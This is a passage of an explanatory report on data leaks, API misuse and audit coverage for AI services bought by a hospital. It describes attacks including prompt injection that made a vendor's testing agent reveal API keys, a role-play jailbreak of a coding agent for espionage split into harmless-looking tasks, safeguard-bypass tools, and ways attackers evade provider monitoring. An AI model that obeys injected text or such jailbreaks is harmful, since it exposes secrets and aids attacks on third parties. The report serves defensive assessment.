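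A famous book probably appears in the training data many times, in full and in quotation, whereas a referral letter would appear once, if at all. A hospital can therefore learn little from the result about how likely a model is to repeat one patient's letter. The more realistic danger is that a vendor fine-tunes a model on one hospital's letters, perhaps for several rounds, and then uses the same model to serve others. Filters offer limited help because, as Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2023, blocking word-for-word copying still lets through memorised text with small changes of style, such as different capitalisation.

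### Mix-ups between customers

Model providers save money by serving many customers from the same machines, so a fault in the shared parts can expose one customer's data to another. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other users' conversations in their own chat history, and OpenAI took the service offline.

OpenAI explained a few days later that ChatGPT fetched account data from a cache over a pool of shared connections. If a request broke off at the wrong moment, its reply stayed in the connection and could go to the next user of that connection. A change to OpenAI's servers on the day of the leak had made broken-off requests much more common. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including names, addresses and the last four digits of their cards. OpenAI fixed the open-source library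 that caused the fault and added checks that each reply belonged to the user who received it.

An ordinary software bug caused this leak, and the language model played no part in it. Auditors of online services have long worried about bugs of this kind, but a review of access rights would probably have missed this one because it depended on timing.

### What response times reveal

Prompt caching creates a subtler leak. When a model processes a request, it calculates intermediate results for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a new request begins with the same text as a recent one, the service can reuse the stored results for that part. This saves money and shortens the wait for the first token of the answer, but an outsider can infer from the shorter wait that somebody else has recently sent the same text.

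Suppose an insurer has a copy of a patient's 4,000-token referral letter and wants to know whether the hospital has just put it through the assistant. Assume the insurer can send requests to the same model, all customers share one cache, and the insurer knows the vendor's system prompt, which precedes the letter. An uncached request of this length takes about 430 milliseconds to produce its first token, and a mostly cached one takes about 390. The insurer first sends random text of the same length and waits 432 milliseconds. It then sends the system prompt and the letter, and waits 388. The faster reply suggests the letter was already in the cache.

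One timing measurement proves little, because network delays can easily exceed 40 milliseconds. The insurer can't simply repeat the test, because its own request put the letter in the cache. If the insurer gets a single word near the beginning wrong, nothing after that word will match.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 API providers for this leak in September and October 2024. One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. Another, playing the attacker, sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the wait for a response. The researchers compared 250 of these waits with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache among all their customers, including OpenAI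 for a model that converts text into numbers for searching. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as separating the caches of different organisations.

Confirming a guessed prompt is much easier than recovering an unknown one. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts token by token but failed because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. They expect recovery to be easier when the attacker already knows the form of the prompt and only a few personal details vary.

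Giving each organisation its own cache doesn't separate customers who share one account. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many model providers, uses its own accounts by default. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, in late 2025. It found that customers who went to a provider directly did not share a cache with one another, but customers who went through OpenRouter did, at all three providers. Groq reported cached text in every test between two OpenRouter customers, and OpenAI in only 4.8% of tests. At Fireworks, the evidence came from response times, which averaged 428 milliseconds for new prompts and 386 for cached ones.

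The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider credentials. Fahey warns that an attacker could reconstruct other customers' prompts, but the experiments used random letters and did not recover any customer's text. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey gave it access.

The hospital's vendor could create the same weakness by sending every hospital's requests through one account. The hospitals would then share a cache, even though the model provider isolated accounts from each other as promised.

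### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the words of an answer but not the size or timing of the packets that carry it. Many services send an answer a few tokens at a time so that the user can start reading at once, which makes the packets' sizes and timing depend on the text. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft used these sizes and timings to infer what a user had asked about. The attacker only needs to watch the encrypted traffic, as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could.

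Researchers tested whether packet sizes and timings can reveal the topic of a conversation with a language model. With a language model's help, they wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings, and tested them on versions of the question that were not in the training data. The score combined the share of target conversations a classifier detected with the share of its detections that were correct. Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models, between 82% and 84% for Google's Gemini models, and lower for Amazon's Nova models.

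Real traffic would contain far fewer conversations on the topic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to one target conversation among 10,000 others. For the same 17 models, they expect every alarm to be correct if the attacker settles for catching 5–20% of the targets. That projection rests on a small sample. For several models, the projected share of correct alarms drops from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tries to catch half the targets. One false alarm in about 2,300 unrelated conversations would produce that drop. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would set off about four false alarms, while the attacker would catch the one target only half the time. The perfect scores therefore mean only that no false alarm occurred in the test, and McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise reading the results cautiously.

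The researchers told the providers about the problem in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed it by August, Mistral followed in September and Microsoft in October, and some other providers declined or never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of the answer. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, although McDonald and Bar Or think the attack probably no longer poses a practical risk. Sending several tokens at once worked well for most models but poorly for GPT-4o mini. Adding fake packets also helped but required two to three times the traffic.

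All these tests used short, single questions. An attacker would have to train a classifier on traffic from an assistant that summarises long records to spy on the hospital, which nobody in this study tried.

### Retrieval that ignores the reader's permissions

A hospital's record system may block a receptionist from opening a psychiatric file, but the hospital's AI assistant may still summarise that file if the receptionist asks. The assistant usually copies documents in advance, cuts them into passages and stores them in an index so that it can search them quickly. The program that builds the index often has permission to open every document. If the assistant then searches the whole index regardless of who is asking, it can reveal text from documents that person isn't allowed to open.

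The app has to store access rights with each passage and remove any the user isn't allowed to see before the model receives them. An instruction in the system prompt to respect access rights is not enough, because the model does not always follow instructions. The app also has to keep the stored rights up to date. If a nurse moves to another ward and the index updates only once a week, the assistant may keep revealing the old ward's records to that nurse for days.

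Even when a generative AI service correctly filters files by the user's permissions, it can expose files that somebody shared too widely years ago. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, searches with the permissions of the employee who asks. A salary list that the whole company could open, but that nobody knew about, may therefore turn up in an answer to an innocent question. The fault lies in the customer's own access rights, which no certificate for the vendor covers.

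### Staff who use unapproved tools

A doctor may paste a patient's letter into a personal chatbot account. The hospital then has no contract with the provider, consumer terms apply, and the provider may train on the letter if the doctor has left that setting on. In the best-known case, Korean media reported in spring 2023 that Samsung engineers had put source code and a meeting transcript into ChatGPT within weeks of being allowed to use it. Samsung then restricted such tools.

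Cyberhaven, which sells software that tracks the movement of company data, reported in 2023 that 11% of what employees pasted into ChatGPT was confidential. It found this by monitoring its own customers, and fewer than 5% of their employees had pasted anything confidential. In a 2024 survey of about 7,000 people in seven countries by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe, a company that sells security training, 38% of employees said they had given sensitive work information to AI tools without their employer's permission. The 11% and 38% are not comparable, because the first is a share of pasted data and the second is a share of employees. Both organisations also have an interest in the problem, and both figures predate the spread of AI into most office software.

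### Which leaks a familiar audit can find

Auditors of ordinary online services already inspect settings, contracts and access rights. Those checks are enough to find some of these leaks, but finding others requires experiments on the model or the machines that run it.

| Leak | Familiar audit work | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Stored requests | Compare contracts, retention settings and the features in use; check deletion records | None needed |
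| Memorisation | Trace whether customers' data entered any training set | Try to extract known passages from the model |
| Mix-ups between customers | Review how the software separates customers; read incident reports | Run marked data from two test customers under heavy load |
| Prompt cache | Find out which customers share an account | Compare response times between two accounts |
| Encrypted traffic | Check that padding is on | Record traffic and train a classifier on it |
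| Retrieval | Compare access rights in the index with those in the record system; ask questions from restricted accounts | None needed |
| Unapproved tools | Check the customer's own policies and network logs | None needed |

One of Gu and colleagues' cache tests used up to 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models they examined, so an auditor could afford to repeat it whenever the vendor changed its model or gateway. Testing for memorisation is harder because a model can invent a convincing patient letter as well as reproduce a real one. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs the training data, which usually only the company that trained the model has.

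## What does misuse through an API involve, and whom does it harm?

The leaks described so far harm the customer whose data gets out. People also misuse generative AI services to run a model at someone else's expense, copy it, or attack others. The victim may never have used the service.

### Stolen keys and resold access

An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request so that the model provider knows which account to charge. Anyone who has the string can usually send requests in the account holder's name. If a programmer leaves the hospital vendor's key in published code, or builds it into the phone app that doctors download, an outsider can copy it.

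Attackers search for these mistakes on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, converted them back into readable code and scanned them for passwords and keys. Another attacker used prompt injection, planting instructions that led an AI vendor's automated testing system to reveal the vendor's keys for several model providers. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days. One group sold cheap access to Claude, but passed its customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their real Anthropic credentials.

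A thief can sell a stolen key, use it to run the model at the owner's expense, or use it to conceal their identity, since the provider's records show the owner's name. An agent exploring a network resends much of its history at each step, so each request might use 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At Claude Opus 4.5's launch prices in November 2025, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, each request would cost 10 cents for input and 2.5 cents for output. At one request per second, the account holder would owe $10,800 a day.

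Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks. At the assumed rate, three weeks of use would cost about $227,000. Anthropic does not give the actual bill, and discounts for repeated text would reduce it. A monthly spending limit of $5,000 would have stopped a thief spending at that rate after about 11 hours, but it would also have cut off the vendor's own customers for the rest of the month.

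Microsoft took one group of resellers, which it calls Storm-2139, to court. It filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people in December 2024, and two months later it named four of them, who are from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources and used them to enter accounts with several AI services, including the one through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Some members wrote tools to get around the services' safeguards. Others adapted the tools and sold access, and the buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. In its amended complaint, Microsoft alleges that the Iranian defendant controlled stolen API keys and the website and code repositories behind one of the tools.

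These are one party's allegations, but the court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Suspected members then wrote to Microsoft's lawyers, blaming each other. One email described a relay for stolen keys with more than 3,500 users, though the informant had obvious reasons to exaggerate. Unlike the account holders, who were Microsoft's customers and could complain to it, the celebrities had no such relationship with the company.

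### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without breaking into the provider's computers. It sends the model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Providers also distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling somebody else's model usually breaches the terms of service, and it harms the provider, which paid for the original research and computing.

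Carlini and colleagues also extracted part of a model itself in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They exploited the model's last step, which multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but *h* is only a few thousand, so the lists of scores all lie in a space of only *h* dimensions. Anyone who collects more than *h* of these lists can calculate *h* and recover the matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

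The APIs showed the probabilities of only the few likeliest tokens, not the full list of scores, but they let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers raised one token after another into the visible few and used the results to reconstruct the rest. They recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 and estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs. The final matrix is a small part of a model and cannot be run alone, so the attack matters mostly as proof that ordinary API answers can reveal exact weights.

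Distillation has happened on a far larger scale, though it recovers no weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had named seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
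|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

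The periods differ, so the table cannot be used to rank the companies by intensity. The number of exchanges also does not show how much the copying model improved, although Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges. Many of the campaigns sought Claude's reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, because the new model can learn from the intermediate steps.

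Anthropic competes with these companies and cites the campaigns to support American export controls on chips, which it favors. It says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. The claim that distillation attacks are happening is more credible than any single count, since Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google have reported them too.

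Distillation can also expose customers' data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One engineer's requests contained working passwords from several large Chinese companies. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same. SenseTime bought transcripts from intermediaries that had logged their users' conversations with Claude. If the hospital's vendor bought discounted access from such an intermediary, patients' letters could end up in another company's training data even if the model provider kept all its promises. An auditor who traced where the vendor sends its requests would have a fair chance of noticing the intermediary. Forwarding by the model provider itself would be much harder to detect from the vendor's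 side.

### Attacks on people outside the contract

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which tried to break into about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

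The attackers jailbroke the model by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences, and they split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. According to Anthropic's full report, the sustained nature of the attack led to its detection, but the role-play had hidden the campaign long enough for it to get under way. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and informed the affected organisations and the authorities. It published the case on 13 November. The report omits the victims' names, the date the campaign began and any technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own logs. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how many days passed between the first malicious request and the first ban.

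In a later case, in spring 2026, a lone activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. The activist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform. The key thefts therefore harmed both the companies that owned the keys and the people in those records.

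OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026 that it had banned groups of accounts from Russia and Iran that used ChatGPT in influence campaigns. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the Russian operators used it mainly to write reports to their superiors. In those reports, they described running a fake think tank in Latin America and tricking schools in Peru into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish report on one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for admirers of such nationalists. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles attributed to seven invented journalists and pitch them to editors.

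OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had banned, and neither KJZZ nor CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* gives the date OpenAI first noticed them. According to CNA, outlets ran nearly 100 of the Iranian articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The campaign had therefore been getting articles published for more than a year when OpenAI announced the bans, though that doesn't establish when the operators began using ChatGPT. The Russian reports are poor evidence of what that campaign achieved, because its operators had asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for. OpenAI could not confirm everything they claimed.

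### Requests meant to run up a bill

Someone can also harm a service by using its normal functions excessively. A long input costs more to process than a short one, and an agent may make dozens of calls to the model to answer a single question. Suppose the hospital's vendor also offers a public chatbot for questions about appointments. At the prices above, a visitor who pastes in 200,000 tokens of nonsense costs the vendor $1 for the input alone. With little more than a short script, the visitor could send 10,000 such requests and cost the vendor $10,000.

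Who pays depends on the contracts. The model provider charges the vendor by the token, and the vendor may pass the cost to the hospital or, under a fixed fee, absorb it. If the provider sells a flat subscription, the provider pays. Other users may have to wait longer while the machines are busy. The vendor can prevent most of this by refusing very long inputs, restricting the number of steps an agent may take and counting tokens per user. Limiting only the number of requests would not be enough, because the 200,000 tokens would count the same as a question about parking.

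### How providers look for misuse

Providers combine several methods against misuse, and attackers have found ways around each of them. Identity checks make it harder to open accounts under false names. If Anthropic sees signs of abuse, such as use from a country where it does not sell access, it can ask the account holder for proof of identity and ban those who fail to provide it. Someone using a stolen key avoids the sign-up check because the key's owner has already passed it. Criminals can also get real people to pass checks for them. One attacker in Anthropic's September report ran pages that imitated other services' verification pages. Victims completed a genuine identity check there, and the attacker took over the verified session.

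Rate limits cap how much each account can use in a given time. They work against a single heavy user, but large campaigns spread their requests across many accounts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of fewer than 860 per account, or about one every 100 seconds, which would be unremarkable for a business customer.

Classifiers look for requests that resemble known abuse, so they have trouble when each request is harmless on its own, as in the espionage case. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anyone might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Legitimate use can look similar. A hospital's AI assistant sends the same system prompt in very high volume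 for one narrow task, so a classifier that relied on repetition alone could block it.

Investigators therefore rely heavily on linking accounts. They compare payment methods, internet addresses and timing to find out which accounts belong together. In February, Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts were sending synchronised traffic and sharing payment methods. Attackers respond by mixing their requests with other people's. One reselling network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and combined distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba soon moved its requests to another group.

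Some leads come from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a tip from WhatsApp. The scammers had used ChatGPT to support investment, romance and gambling frauds. A messaging company may see the victims' side of a fraud, while the model provider sees what looks like a request for help with a friendly message.

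### Why monitoring conflicts with confidentiality

To link accounts or recognise an attack that someone has split into harmless pieces, a provider has to compare requests over days or weeks, so it must keep some record of them. Customers with confidential data don't want it to keep any. Anthropic has largely resolved this conflict in favour of monitoring for its most capable models, with a storage rule that overrides most customers' zero retention.

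A provider can reduce the conflict by running a classifier on each request as it arrives and storing the score, the time, the sender's address and the number of tokens, but not the text. Those records are enough to detect a stolen key that is suddenly used all night from another country, and a vendor could use them to dispute a bill. They are much less useful for working out what someone was trying to do. OpenAI, for example, learned about the fake think tank from the text of the operators' reports.

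Reading that text can expose people who have done nothing wrong. In the Moonshot case, Anthropic's investigators could describe the internal code and passwords entered by an engineer who thought the requests were going to Kimi and had no contract with Anthropic. The investigators were looking into Moonshot, but a hospital would be right to ask who could read its letters if the vendor's traffic looked suspicious. Anthropic limits who may open stored conversations, which makes this more acceptable, but an approved reviewer could still read the letters.

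### Whose interests customer assurance protects

Vendors commission audit reports to win customers who ask for them, so the audits focus on the customer's own data and the reliability of the service. They cover some API misuse. An auditor can check that the vendor keeps its API keys out of app code, replaces them regularly and limits spending. These measures protect the vendor and the hospital from paying for a thief's use of a stolen key, and they leave the thief one fewer account from which to attack others.

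The roughly thirty organisations that the espionage group targeted, by contrast, depended on how quickly Anthropic noticed an attack by one of its users, whether or not they were customers themselves. Those that were not customers had no reason to request a report, and a report written for customers might not have covered how quickly Anthropic notices such attacks. The same is true of the celebrities in the Microsoft case and the editors who printed the invented journalists' work.

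The public learns about misuse mostly from the providers, which choose the cases they publish. Anthropic has said that it banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. Without an estimate of how many accounts it missed, readers can't tell whether that number reflects excellent detection or poor detection of a much larger problem. An independent assessor could get closer to an answer by opening test accounts, using them to imitate a known campaign against machines set up for the purpose, and measuring how long the accounts stayed open.

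The hospital has little reason to pay for such a test, and its interests may even conflict with the test's purpose. If two model providers had equally clean reports, both the hospital and an attacker would have good reason to prefer the one that keeps no record of their requests.

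## What do SOC 2 and ISO certificates say about an AI service?

The hospital will usually ask the vendor for a SOC 2 report, an ISO certificate or both. Neither document scores the model's behavior. A SOC 2 report can run to dozens of pages and includes the controls the auditor examined. An ISO certificate is short and names the company, the standard and the activities covered, while the detailed findings normally stay with the vendor and the certification body.

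### How a SOC 2 examination works

In a SOC 2 examination, the vendor's own management first writes a description of the service, covering the machines and software behind it, the data it handles, the people who run it and the procedures they follow. Management also signs an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. The auditor then gathers evidence and gives an opinion on those claims.

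Auditors judge the controls against the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023). They can apply these criteria to a whole company or a single division. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, counts 61 criteria in the five categories, 33 of them in Security. Fitzgerald, who works for the audit-preparation software company Secureframe, says Security is compulsory and companies add the other four according to what they promise customers. Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, however, told Journal of Accountancy that an examination can cover any combination of the five. This disagreement matters little in practice, because the Security criteria are the common basis for the other categories.

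The optional categories matter a great deal to a hospital. Privacy alone has 18 criteria, and a vendor can get a clean opinion from a Security-only examination in which the auditor considers none of them.

Each criterion describes an outcome, such as restricting access to data according to people's roles, and the company chooses its own controls to achieve it. The AICPA adds points of focus, which are features an auditor may consider. A company's controls do not have to address every point, according to *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a summary by the accounting firm Baker Tilly. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion.

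METR's report is a Type I, which covers the design of the controls on one date. QuesTek's is a Type II, which also covers how the controls operated over a period, often six or twelve months. For example, METR promises to remove a departing employee's access within three days. A Type II auditor would test this by picking people from a list of everyone who left during the period and comparing each person's last day with the date their accounts were closed.

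Auditors usually test a sample, so they can miss failures. Suppose the vendor's engineers skip the required approval for 5% of software changes, and the auditor checks 25 changes at random. The chance that all 25 were approved, so that the auditor finds nothing wrong, is 0.95 to the power of 25, or about 28%. If the engineers skipped approval for 10% of changes, the chance would fall to about 7%. If a control operates only once a quarter, the auditor can examine at most four instances a year.

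An auditor who finds a change without an approval records it as an exception, and management usually adds an explanation. The auditor then considers how serious the failure is and whether other controls make up for it. A report can therefore list several exceptions and still carry a clean, or "unqualified", opinion. If the controls fail to meet a criterion, the auditor qualifies the opinion, or gives an adverse one if the failures are widespread. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence disclaims an opinion. A hospital that reads only the opinion will miss the exceptions, which may involve a control it cares about.

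### What METR's report contains

METR's 40-page report shows what these parts look like. It opens with the opinion of the auditor, Insight Assurance, followed by management's one-page assertion and then a description of the platform. The description covers the servers, the software, the roles of about 30 staff, four classes of data and procedures such as those for software updates. The last part lists the company's controls under each Security criterion. Because this is a Type I report, it contains no test results or exceptions.

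A long table of controls can have fewer distinct measures than rows. METR, for example, lists the same scan for software vulnerabilities under eight different criteria. This repetition is legitimate because one measure can serve several purposes, but it makes the number of rows a poor guide to thoroughness.

The auditor signed the opinion on 16 December 2025, four and a half months after the date it covers. In the meantime, METR had changed the main program it used for its tests, which it disclosed in the description. By the day of publication, the system therefore already differed somewhat from the one the opinion covers.

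METR's platform connects to the major AI providers, but none of its listed controls mentions AI, models or prompts. These cover areas such as background checks, passwords, encryption, firewalls and approval of changes. This is not necessarily a flaw, because the platform is for internal use and METR's security commitments concern access, monitoring and encryption. But it means an auditor can give a clean opinion on a platform that runs AI models without examining any control specific to AI.

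### What a carve-out leaves to the hospital

The vendor can carve out its model provider only after someone decides that the provider is a subservice organisation. Under the AICPA's guidance, this is a supplier whose controls a company needs, together with its own, to keep its promises to customers. The accounting firm KSM calls the wording "very subjective". METR treats Amazon Web Services as a subservice organisation, but lists OpenAI only in its table of software, as an "AI tool" alongside Slack and a password manager. A similar listing would be hard to defend for the hospital's assistant, because the model provider receives the patients' records.

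The vendor could include the provider in the examination instead of carving it out, but the provider would then have to describe its own controls, sign an assertion and let the vendor's auditor test those controls. For a provider with thousands of business customers, commissioning one report and giving it to all of them is far cheaper than doing this for each one, so a carve-out is usually sensible. The hospital then has to read the vendor's and the provider's reports together.

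The vendor has to state what kinds of controls it assumes the provider has. METR lists two for Amazon, guarding the data centres and destroying old hardware, although it also relies on Amazon for storage, databases, logging and managing permissions. The auditor's opinion holds only if Amazon applies those two controls. An equally short list for a model provider would be of little use to a hospital, which needs the provider to delete requests on time and keep customers' caches separate.

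The vendor may also list controls that the customer must apply, though METR requires none. The hospital's vendor would probably expect the hospital to close the accounts of doctors who leave and to keep access rights in the record system correct. If the hospital neglects either, patients' data may leak even if all the vendor's controls work.

Suppose the vendor sends a clean SOC 2 Type II report that covers Security and Confidentiality for the year to 30 June 2026 but excludes the model provider's controls.

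| The hospital's question | What the report would establish | What else the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the vendor close former employees' accounts on time? | Yes, as far as the sample shows | Nothing more for that year |
| Does the model provider delete requests on schedule? | Nothing | The provider's own report and contract terms |
| Can a receptionist get a summary of a psychiatric file? | Something, if the vendor lists a control on retrieval | Questions asked from a restricted account |
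| Can hidden text in a letter change a summary? | Little, unless the auditor tested the effect of a control against it | Results of an attack test |
| Is today's model the one that ran during the audit? | Nothing | A record of model versions |

The hospital might find the answer to the second question in the provider's own report, but only if that report covers the API and retention arrangement the vendor uses. The dates of the two reports also have to match. If the provider's report ends in March 2026, the hospital has no audit evidence on the provider for the last three months of the vendor's period. The provider may in turn have carved out the cloud company that houses its machines, in which case the hospital would need a third report.

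Few hospitals will read all three, but they can ask the vendor to show that someone on its staff has. METR, for instance, says it reviews Amazon's SOC 2 report every year. In a Type II examination, the auditor could check that the vendor carried out such a review, though a signed form would not prove that anyone read the report.

### Why two clean reports can rest on different tests

Including the model provider in a SOC 2 report would not show how thoroughly the auditor examined the AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argued in August 2026 that auditors choose which AI evidence to add, because the SOC 2 criteria date from 2017 and their points of focus from 2022. Two clean reports may therefore rest on different tests. The Alliance was promoting its own AI scheme, so its account of SOC 2, a competitor, needs checking.

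The AICPA updated its guidance on the SOC 2 criteria in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) notes that the update revised the points of focus but left the criteria unchanged. According to Fitzgerald, the AICPA is still working on guidance for applying the criteria to AI components.

Two vendors that sell the same kind of assistant may receive the same audit opinion, in nearly the same words, even if only one lists attack tests among its controls. The first vendor names a firewall, an access policy and a yearly risk assessment as its protection against outside threats, and its auditor checks all three. The second has the same controls but also requires specialists to attack the assistant with hostile letters before each release, and a manager to block the release if too many attacks succeed. Its auditor also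 checks the records of those tests.

The hospital can still tell them apart, because a SOC 2 Type II report, unlike a bare certificate, describes each control and how the auditor tested it. This helps only if someone at the hospital notices that a control is missing and the auditor actually did the tests. The AICPA warns that auditors don't always do them.

### How far the existing criteria reach

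Many accountants consider the current criteria sufficient. LBMC's *Navigating Generative AI Risk Management Through SOC 2 Compliance*, from a firm that sells these audits, calls them "broad enough" for companies to develop controls for the risks of generative AI. It assigns criteria to each of twelve such risks from a profile by NIST, the US standards institute. For information security, which includes prompt injection and poisoned training data, it assigns the criteria on access, change management and the information a company uses to monitor its controls. AAFCPAs' *SOC Reports* (2026), from another audit firm, also presents SOC 2 as a way to document how a company designs and governs its AI systems.

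This view has a lot in its favour, because many AI incidents involve failures that auditors have known about for years. Thieves find API keys that programmers left in public code and use them to run up bills on a model. The attackers at Binance found a deployment credential on an employee's machine. A vendor that buys access from a dubious reseller has a supplier problem. Good logs help after any of these incidents, whether or not a model was involved.

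Prompt injection itself partly supports the argument, because the most dependable protection against it is to limit what the assistant can open and do. SOC 2 auditors have tested this kind of access control for years. An auditor who confirms that the hospital's assistant can open only one patient's record at a time has confirmed a valuable protection, even without testing the assistant with a hostile letter.

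Broad criteria also don't go out of date as quickly as a list of known attacks. One of the current Security criteria requires protection against threats from outside the system's boundaries. That includes a referral letter with a hidden instruction, even though the criterion was written in 2017 without such letters in mind.

But a company can meet the same criterion without considering the letter. METR meets it with seven controls, including firewalls, encrypted connections, intrusion detection and regular updates. If the hospital's vendor listed the same seven, none would apply to the contents of a letter from the hospital's own record system. A good auditor would ask about that risk, but the criteria do not require auditors to.

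LBMC recommends restricting access to the part of the system that handles the prompt. This would stop an intruder from rewriting the vendor's instructions, but someone who plants text in a letter doesn't need that access, because the app itself adds the letter to the prompt. LBMC also concedes that auditors cannot give reasonable assurance on what an AI system produces, only on the controls around it. Sensiba, an audit firm that offers a separate examination of model performance, also says in *AI Accuracy* that SOC reports do not validate a model's logic or check it for bias.

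A diligent vendor can use the criteria to cover AI risks, but a customer can't assume from a clean opinion that the vendor has done so.

### The criteria proposed for 2027

In October 2026 the AICPA published draft criteria that would narrow this gap. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists new points of focus on prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data, model monitoring and several other AI topics. The draft would also cut the criteria to 50, mostly by merging or dropping Security criteria, which would fall from 33 to 20.

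Fitzgerald cites a count that found AI language under 17 of the 50. Prompt injection and staff use of unapproved AI tools come under access control. Under vendor management, auditors would have a clearer basis for asking how a company evaluates the AI models and APIs it depends on. That would help the hospital, because a vendor would find it harder to treat its model provider as just another piece of software.

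The AICPA proposed adding points of focus on AI rather than a separate criterion, which is consistent with the accountants' view that AI risks fit into existing categories. Auditors need not apply each point, so two vendors with quite different AI controls could both receive clean opinions. Fitzgerald still expects the change to shape auditors' questions. This seems likely, because an auditor who ignores a listed point may have to explain why.

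The AICPA is accepting comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. A twelve-month examination starting on that date would produce a report in early 2029. The AICPA is also consulting on what companies must put in their system descriptions (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). Separately, it has joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to offer an AI certification (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

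### What ISO certifies

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are standards for management systems. A management system is the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to set goals, deal with risks and correct its mistakes. ISO/IEC 27001 is for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is for managing the development and use of AI.

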